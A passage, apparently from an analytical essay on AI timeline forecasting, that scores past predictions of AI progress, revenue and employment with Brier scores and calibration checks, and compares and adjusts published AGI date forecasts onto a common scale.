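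The main objection is that the bond market may be wrong. Most bondholders are not experts on AI, and many, such as pension funds and central banks, hold bonds for reasons unrelated to growth forecasts. Someone sure that a boom is coming could bet on higher rates, but would have to keep paying for that bet until other investors changed their minds, perhaps for a decade. Someone who expects extinction has even less to gain, because the winnings would come too late to spend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that if markets are mistaken, anyone who knows better can make a lot of money as soon as others catch on, and that very few people have tried.

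The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If AI first raises wages and later depresses them, as in the small model above, AI's owners might become very rich while most workers expect to earn less. Those workers would want to save more, and their savings would hold interest rates down even if a boom were coming.

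## Checking past forecasts against what happened

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. LEAP's median expert forecasts AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, and bond investors don't seem to expect anything unusual for 30 years. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but many of the same people and organisations also made forecasts about 2025 and 2026, so we can check whether those tended to be too early or too late.

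Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The underlying data mostly support this for tests of ability, but the results for revenue and the wider economy differ.

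### How to score a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The overall score is the average across questions.

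Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results, including those for three questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models.

| Would OpenAI raise its rating for this risk? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
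| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Models acting autonomously | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.26 |

The median forecast was on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions, but it scored slightly worse overall than answering 50% every time because it was so far off on the third. All three answers turned out to be "yes", so someone who gave a 90% chance to any dramatic AI development would have scored 0.01, which is much better. Three questions are too few to distinguish good judgement from a habit of expecting dramatic developments.

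Predictions without probabilities are harder to judge. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. How impressive that 48% success rate is depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made.

For dates and quantities, forecasters usually give a range, and the test is how often the outcome falls inside it. About 80% of a good forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the outcome. Todd reports that three of his own five forecasts were within his ranges. If those were 80% ranges, he should have expected four. But the chance of getting three or fewer with perfectly judged ranges is

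1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.26

so his result is only weak evidence that his ranges were too narrow. If he had made 50 independent forecasts and only 30 outcomes had fallen inside, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Both of Todd's misses were too slow, but two misses fall on the same side half the time by luck.

Forecasters can pass this test with uselessly wide ranges, so a fair comparison also has to penalize width. One standard score for 80% ranges is the width of the range in years plus ten times the number of years by which it missed the outcome. If something happens in 2026, a forecast of 2028 to 2034 scores 6 + 20, or 26. A forecast of 2027 to 2060 scores 33 + 10, or 43, which is worse even though it missed by less.

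### Benchmarks and the speed of progress

When Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast AI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more than most of the panel did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

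Todd thinks he partly misread how benchmark scores grow. He now counts a rise from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to convert scores to odds, or successes per failure. FrontierMath's best score was 2% just before the end of 2024 and about 40% a year later, so the odds doubled about five times in 2025. Continuing at that rate would have given 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%, while a straight line through the same two scores would have given 69%.

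The forecast depends a lot on the starting point, though. OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% in December 2024. Someone who started from 24% instead of 2% would have seen the odds only double in 2025 and forecast 54% for September 2026.

Forecasters also had to choose between a slow trend and a fast one in spring 2026, when LEAP asked what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. By May 8, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

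The experts' 3.4 hours matches METR's older trend, since a figure that doubles every seven months grows from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 8.4 months that were left. With the more recent doubling times of 3.6 to 4 months, it would reach 6.4 to 7.5 hours. Todd, who forecast 6 hours, thinks he is on track. He says his earlier forecasts were often halfway between the pre-2024 trend and the faster one since, because in early 2025 it wasn't clear that the faster trend would last.

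The 421 AI Digest forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |

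The AI Digest forecasters predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. At least half a year later, most of the LEAP panel predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026. LEAP's members had more recent evidence and were still further off, so a lack of information can't fully explain their error. The AI Digest forecasters came mostly from its newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their optimism matched AI progress in 2025 well, though they overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified.

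### A famous problem in mathematics, 28 years early

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

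An error of 28 years is less serious than it sounds, because a median date leaves some probability for much earlier ones. Under the simplest curve used for these surveys, someone whose median is about 29 years away gives the event a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. A reviewer who searches dozens of forecasts for the most striking failure will probably find an event that happened despite being given such a low chance.

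Later forecasts weren't much better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. They gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. If OpenAI's proof counts as a solution, his Brier score for the 2027 date will be 0.86 and the experts' will be 0.81. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did expect such progress in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

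Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. The middle half of their probability ran from just before 2030 to August 2045, and 26.5% fell before 2030. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. If the Navier–Stokes proof meets both conditions by, say, 2028, the date will probably fall in the earliest quarter of the distribution. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a result that early on one question in four.

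The wording could still change the result. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had used AI in August to prove a similar result for the simpler Euler equations. Buckmaster says rumours of this work reached OpenAI before its announcement. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* covers the dispute over who deserves credit. The dispute does not affect LEAP's question, which accepts substantial assistance, but it could matter for a question that requires an AI to work independently.

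It is also a little unfair to judge the December 2024 survey by what people knew later. Respondents who answered early that month did so before o3 raised AI's score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Some of AI Impacts' other forecasts have been more accurate. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing each of two tasks by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself. Coding agents can probably do both by now, two years early, which is an ordinary error for a median forecast made five years ahead.

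### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best data on superforecasters come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers so far. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened in AI.

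| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, superforecasters much more so. The four outcomes are closely related, because a model that is good at one of these tests tends to be good at the others, so we can't simply multiply the probabilities in each column. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' combined probability would be 65 times the superforecasters', which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.8.

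AI experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters because they expected faster progress and AI happened to move fast. Climate experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but on two questions this made them less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

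Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favored these rules. Still, anyone who departs from the trend in a short-term AI forecast should have a specific reason.

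Superforecasters seem to have learned from these errors. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. So their 2022 beliefs are not a good reason to move all their current dates earlier.

### What AI company leaders predicted

According to Todd, when AI company leaders said something was six months away, you would have done pretty well to expect it in six to 18 months. This judgement is looser than the others because the leaders rarely give probabilities or define exactly what they are predicting.

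In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected that AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish (Observer, 2026), which gives him until January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most research tasks of two to four hours without help, so by that standard the prediction looks likely to miss. Multiplying the wait by up to three, as in Todd's rule, would extend the window to as late as January 2029.

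The same month, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A company can reach that point while people still decide what to build, check the result and fix failures. Amodei might already be right if we count lines of code, but an employer who still pays engineers would disagree. A prediction about wages has to specify which paid work AI will take over, and most of the leaders' predictions don't.

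### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains so many numbers and dates. Its authors measure its accuracy by pace, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, in the scenario a leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, which is a pace of roughly a third.

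AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. It averages over categories, such as revenue and benchmarks. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the authors didn't want those to dominate.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

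By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but they had also stopped grading the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included one of the scenario's worst misses. The scenario had forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Because of these changes, comparing the two grades doesn't show how much faster events moved in 2026.

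One of the grades depends on whether progress is compared with the authors' original model or with the curve they first published, which contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

Their worst numerical prediction was about public attention. The share of Americans who tell a survey that technology is the country's most important problem has hardly changed. They also think the scenario's account of mid-2026 was partly wrong, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects and AI companies' security is worse than the scenario assumed.

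The authors assigned these grades themselves and chose both the measures and the method of averaging. They list enough misses that deliberate flattery seems unlikely. Todd, who had no part in the scenario, considers it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. The scenario described what the authors thought most likely to happen, and their median dates were later than the scenario's. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028.

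Their dates have moved in both directions, later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, which is a better sign than AI Impacts' dates moving earlier every time. But their newer formal model underestimated the pace of progress in the same year that the scenario overestimated it. The model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. A good record for the scenario therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model, which now produces the group's dates, is accurate.

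### Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected

Revenue is the part of the record that bears most directly on the wage-bill ratio. All the figures in the table are annualised.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest forecasters | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
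| *AI 2027* | Leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known |

The AI Digest forecasters expected very fast progress and still underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. With the same growth from that figure, they would have forecast $21.8 billion, so the old data explain about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many of them expected it to double or triple.

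Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, revenue more than tripled again. It doubled about every five months in 2025 and every four months in early 2026. Erdil's preferred assumption is that the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, which would have reduced it by more than half over 2025. That slowdown had not begun by July 2026, but this doesn't refute Erdil, because he was forecasting a different measure of revenue over a much longer period.

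Revenue growth may have slowed since July. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion in September to OpenAI's corrected figure of about $50 billion gives $115 billion, which would mean that revenue had been doubling every ten months since July. This comparison is shaky because the two companies count sales through partners differently. But revenue would have to nearly double in the last three months of the year to reach Todd's forecast of $225 billion, unless other companies contribute a great deal. He thinks this may be the one forecast on which he was too optimistic.

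Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, though revenue may be an exception. Revenue is much better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but some of it comes from experiments that companies may abandon.

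### Little change in growth and jobs so far

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, well above the 2.5% that economists forecast for the late 2020s. But one quarter is weak evidence about a five-year average. Axios also reported in November that investment in building AI contributed to the upward revision of the third-quarter figure, and building data centres raises output even if the AI they run replaces no workers.

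Workers' share of income has fallen slightly. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year they make up less than half since records began in 1929. AI replacing workers would lower this share, but so would high profits for any other reason.

The clearest sign of an effect is among young people in exposed jobs. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited by Observer, unemployment at the end of 2025 was 5.7% among recent graduates and 4.4% overall.

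Economists disagree about what causes graduate unemployment. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, notes that many blame high interest rates and suspect that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs caused by bad management.

Labour force participation has fallen faster than economists expected. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the median economist in the study by Karger and colleagues forecast a fall of about 1.6 points over five years. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and Futurism gives a more recent figure of about 61.9%, so nearly half of the forecast fall has already happened. An ageing population and lower immigration also reduce participation, so the fall doesn't measure AI's effect, and it's far too soon to extend the trend.

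People seem to be using AI at work slightly more than expected. Most forecasters in Todd's review thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That is still a small share, which helps explain how AI could beat so many forecasts of its abilities while the economy changed so little.

The lack of economic disruption so far is weak evidence about whose long-run forecasts are right, because people with very different views expected it. Suppose an economist gave a 95% chance to roughly normal employment in 2026, and someone who expects an AI takeoff in 2028 gave 85%. Normal employment would then favour the economist by only 95 to 85, or about 1.12 to 1. Their forecasts for the 2030s differ much more.

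### Why a good year says little about the next twenty

Most of the misses on AI's abilities have a common cause. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and progress sped up on mathematics, programming and long tasks at the same time. A forecaster who doubted that the faster trend would last predicted too little progress on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon, so all three misses came from one wrong belief. If progress had returned to the older trend, the same forecaster would have done well on all three.

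Accurate short-term forecasts also don't settle what AI progress will lead to. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example of people who disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean for the wider economy. Erdil could forecast every benchmark correctly and still expect remote work to take 20 years to automate.

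In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so picking the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have noticeably changed the long-term estimates. Short-term skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody knows yet whose long-term forecasts are right.

Few detailed forecasts are old enough to check against several years of events. One is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo's forecast also got attention largely because it turned out well, while many others from 2021 have been forgotten. It still counts in his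 favour, because he wrote it before ChatGPT existed and covered much more than a single benchmark.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, in which case both groups will have excellent Brier scores.

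## Putting the dates on one scale and combining them

Published forecasts for AI that can do people's work have median dates from 2027 to 2098. Part of that range reflects real disagreement, but forecasters also date different milestones, attach different conditions and report different statistics. Comparing or combining their dates requires dealing with those differences first.

### From "if it arrives" to an overall date

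LEAP's AGI forecast needs the most adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and separately reports dates that assume AGI arrives by then. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives the overall chance of AGI by that date.

| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
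| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065 reaches 50% in 2057. A lognormal curve through the same points gives 2056, so the shape of the curve makes little difference.

More importantly, LEAP's question is about when a panel will vote that AGI exists. If the panel would need five years after AGI arrives to agree, the median date for AGI itself is about 2052.

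The calculation also assumes that the expert with the median probability is the one with the median date, which may not be true. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century, and their median dates if it arrives are 2040, 2060 and 2050. The separate medians are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's. But the overall median is 2040 for the first expert, around 2070 for the second and 2100 for the third. The middle date is around 2070, 13 years later than 2057. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each expert's own answers first and then taking the median.

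Superforecasters also give 80%, with a date of 2047 if AGI arrives. If their answers have about the same spread as the experts', their overall median is around 2053.

### The main forecasts side by side

The table sorts the main forecasts by the work they cover. "Ability" means AI could do the work, and "use" means AI is doing it.

The Metaculus date comes from a reader who quoted the site's AGI median on 4 September 2026 in a comment on the AI Futures Project's August update. Metaculus has had several questions about human-level AI, including one about "weakly general" AI, and the reader doesn't say which one the median is from. The earlier revenue date comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which extrapolates the leading AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, assuming it grows 4.1-fold a year. The group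 gives this method some weight, but says it's unclear how much revenue would count as AGI.

| Work covered | Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Cost limit | Ability or use | Median or projected date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's trend, extended | Nov 2026 | Tasks that take a person a working year, with 50% success | None | Ability | 2028 to 2031 | – |
| Software | Economists (Karger and colleagues) | Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | Almost all five-day freelance jobs | Human cost | Ability | By the end of 2030 | 61% by the end of 2030 |
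| AI research | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | A company would choose AI over the best human researchers | None | Ability | 2027 | – |
| Text-based tasks | MIT FutureTech | 2026 | 80% to 95% success at minimally sufficient quality | None | Ability | 2029 | – |
| Most desk work | Alexander | June 2026 | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | Ability | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
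| All desk work | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | As good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Ability | About the end of 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| All desk work | Erdil | Apr 2025 | Full automation of remote work | None | Use | 2045 | 30% by 2035 |
| All desk work | LEAP superforecasters | Apr to May 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation | 5 times human cost | Ability | About 2053 | – |
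| All desk work | LEAP experts | Apr to May 2026 | Same as above | 5 times human cost | Ability | 2057 | 20% by 2039, 60% by 2065 |
| All work | AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | HLMI (every task) | Below human cost | Ability | 2042 | – |
| All work | AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | FAOL (every occupation) | Below human cost | Ability | 2098 | – |
| Depends on the question | Metaculus | Sept 2026 | AGI | Depends on the question | Ability | Feb 2033 | – |
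| Any | AI Futures Project | Dec 2025 | AI revenue of $100 trillion a year | None | Use | End of 2031 | – |
| Any | Revenue trend, slowing 30% per doubling | 2026 | AI revenue equal to the world's wages | None | Use | 2063 | 2032 with no slowdown |

The forecasts in the whole table span 71 years. Those for all desk work span about 30 years, so matching the definitions removes more than half of the spread but still leaves a large disagreement.

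The remaining differences in definition don't explain that disagreement, because some of them should have the opposite effect. Lifland and colleagues require AI to match the top experts, which is harder than LEAP's standard of beating a professional at the 90th percentile, yet their date is three decades earlier. They set no cost limit, but at recent rates of price decline, even an AI that cost a hundred times as much as a person would meet LEAP's limit within about two years.

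When the forecasts were made explains only a little more of the gap. In April 2026, the month LEAP's survey opened, Kokotajlo's median for the same top-expert milestone was around mid-2029 and Lifland's was around mid-2033, so they were already at least 23 years apart from LEAP's experts. Most of that gap comes from different beliefs about how AI progress works, such as whether AI that speeds up AI research will soon be able to do everything else.

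AI Impacts' HLMI date is also surprisingly early compared with LEAP's. HLMI includes physical work and has a stricter cost limit, so it should come later, but its date is eight years earlier than even LEAP's 2050 date, which assumes that AGI arrives. Differences between the two groups of respondents, or between the two ways of asking, must shift the date by more than adding physical work does.

### FutureSearch's tracker and the forecasters who changed their minds

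FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools, tries to avoid the problem of definitions by choosing forecasters whose definitions already overlap. Their shared milestone is that "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts 15 sets of forecasts made between 2023 and April 2026. Besides Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil, Todd and Cotra, the forecasters include the AI company leaders Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself.

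This milestone requires a cost ratio below 1, so it is closer to wage parity than LEAP's. But FutureSearch admits that the definition doesn't quite fit what some of the forecasters predicted. Erdil forecasts the automation of all remote work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Going from "most" to "all" could easily double the forecast wait, as it did when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked researchers in 2018 about 90% and 99% of paid tasks.

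The tracker is more reliable for showing how each forecaster's date has changed. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier again. FutureSearch's writer already has a hunch about which way the next update will go, which is a reason to update now.

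AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a longer record for two of the people on the tracker. The last row of the table uses Kokotajlo and colleagues' statement that, by April, both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
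| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | 4 years |

Most of the convergence happened before 2026, mostly because Lifland moved towards Kokotajlo. Since then their forecasts have stayed about four years apart, although they share a definition, a model and most of their evidence. In a discussion of Lifland and colleagues' August update, a reader asked why the two weren't getting closer, and one of the group agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Some of the gap exists because they put different numbers into the model. Lifland also allows more for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and more data about AI progress won't easily settle how large that allowance should be.

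Even one person's forecasts can be based on different definitions. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 is 2030, but he was then forecasting a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. His entry for 2018 is 2070, which the group worked out from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

News reports have mixed up statistics too. According to the AI Futures Project, four newspapers compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with the new model's output when every input is set to its median. That output can be quite different from the median of many simulations. The newspapers also attributed it to Kokotajlo, although the group's website had calculated it from Lifland's inputs. One of the four, the Washington Post, also compared the most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030. His median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so the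 correct comparison is 2028 with December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years.

Some well-known dates don't belong in the table because they come with no probability. For example, Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the definition precise enough to test before giving the prediction a chance of about 6%.

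### Adjusting for cost, physical work and use

A forecaster whose milestone isn't in the table can start from the nearest row and adjust it. The evidence for these adjustments ranges from good to nonexistent.

| Adjustment | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 times human cost to human cost | Up to a year later | Epoch AI's price data, from benchmark questions |
| From practically all tasks to 90% of them | About half the wait | One survey of AI researchers, from 2018 |
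| From ability to use in half of knowledge-work jobs | Ten years later at the median | Alexander's personal forecast |
| From desk work to all work | Later | No direct data |
| From "if nothing slows AI development" to an overall date | Later | No direct data |

The cost adjustment is the smallest and best supported, at 7.5 to 12.5 months. It isn't needed if AI is already cheaper than people when it becomes good enough to do the work. For work that needs a lot of human checking, a forecaster should instead estimate when AI will become reliable enough to need less checking.

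The share of work a forecast covers matters more. LEAP's experts expect an overall wait of 31 years. Halving that gives about 2042 for AI that could do the easiest 90% of desk work, which is much closer to Alexander's 2034 for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The halving rule is rough, so 2042 could easily be wrong by several years, but the result suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between LEAP and Alexander is about the last few occupations.

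For physical work, a forecaster can multiply probabilities:

P(all work by year t) = P(desk work by t) × P(physical work by t, if AI can do desk work by t)

LEAP's experts give a 40% chance that AI will be able to do all desk work by 2050. A forecaster who thinks that, if this happens, there is a 70% chance that robots will also be ready gets 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, for both. The 70% is a guess, and AI Impacts' data can't replace it, because AI Impacts' date, which includes physical work, is earlier than LEAP's date for desk work alone. The 70% should be higher than the overall chance of good robots by 2050, because AI that can do all desk work can also help design robots.

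Alexander's median date for the ability is 2034, and his median delay between ability and use is ten years. Adding them gives 2044, which is too early for the median date of use, because each wait could be much longer than its median but can't be much shorter. If we assume that the delay has a 75% chance of being under 25 years and doesn't depend on when the ability arrives, there is only about a 38% chance that AI is doing half of knowledge-work jobs by 2044. The chance reaches 50% around 2050. If companies adopt more capable AI faster, a later arrival would mean a shorter delay, and the 50% date would be earlier than 2050.

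Finally, the AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out the milestone by the end of 2027 should multiply the group's probability for that date by 0.8, which lowers a 50% chance to 40%.

### How much weight a method deserves

A forecast deserves more trust if it answers a question close to the one at hand, comes from a method that has done well on similar questions, is recent, doesn't depend too heavily on one uncertain assumption, and contains information that the other forecasts don't.

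| Method | Closeness to wage parity | Record | Date | Most sensitive assumption | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Has a cost limit, but requires every task | HLMI date has moved earlier in every round | 2024 | How respondents read the question | High |
| LEAP | Has a cost limit, but requires every desk occupation | Too slow on most AI benchmarks | Spring 2026 | How the panel would vote | Fairly high |
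| Revenue trend | Closest to the wage-bill ratio | Growth has not slowed as fast as Erdil's assumption so far | 2025 to 2026 | How fast growth slows | High |
| AI Futures Project | No cost limit | *AI 2027* close but slightly fast, newer model too slow | November 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic | Low among its own methods |

No method passes all five. The AI Futures Project has by far the most recent forecast, but its recency only helps if the new date reflects new information. Zvi argues that many of the forecasters who moved their dates in November should have moved them months earlier, because the AI companies had been describing their own acceleration all along. If he is right, forecasters who didn't react in November may already have been up to date.

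Independence is the easiest test to overlook. If n forecasts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasts:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Lifland and colleagues used six approaches in November. Their own model, filtered to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending recent growth in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending what its staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. A calculation of how much each gain on a capability index adds to that productivity gave July or December 2027, and Davidson's simple model gave some time in 2027. The dates all fall within about a year and a half, but most of the approaches rely on METR's report or on what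 Anthropic has released about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the six together are as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts, and if the correlation is 0.5, they are as informative as 1.7.

Outsiders also can do little to check the shared evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR gets access at Anthropic's discretion, and that critics doubt that it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra, who finds the acceleration alarming, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

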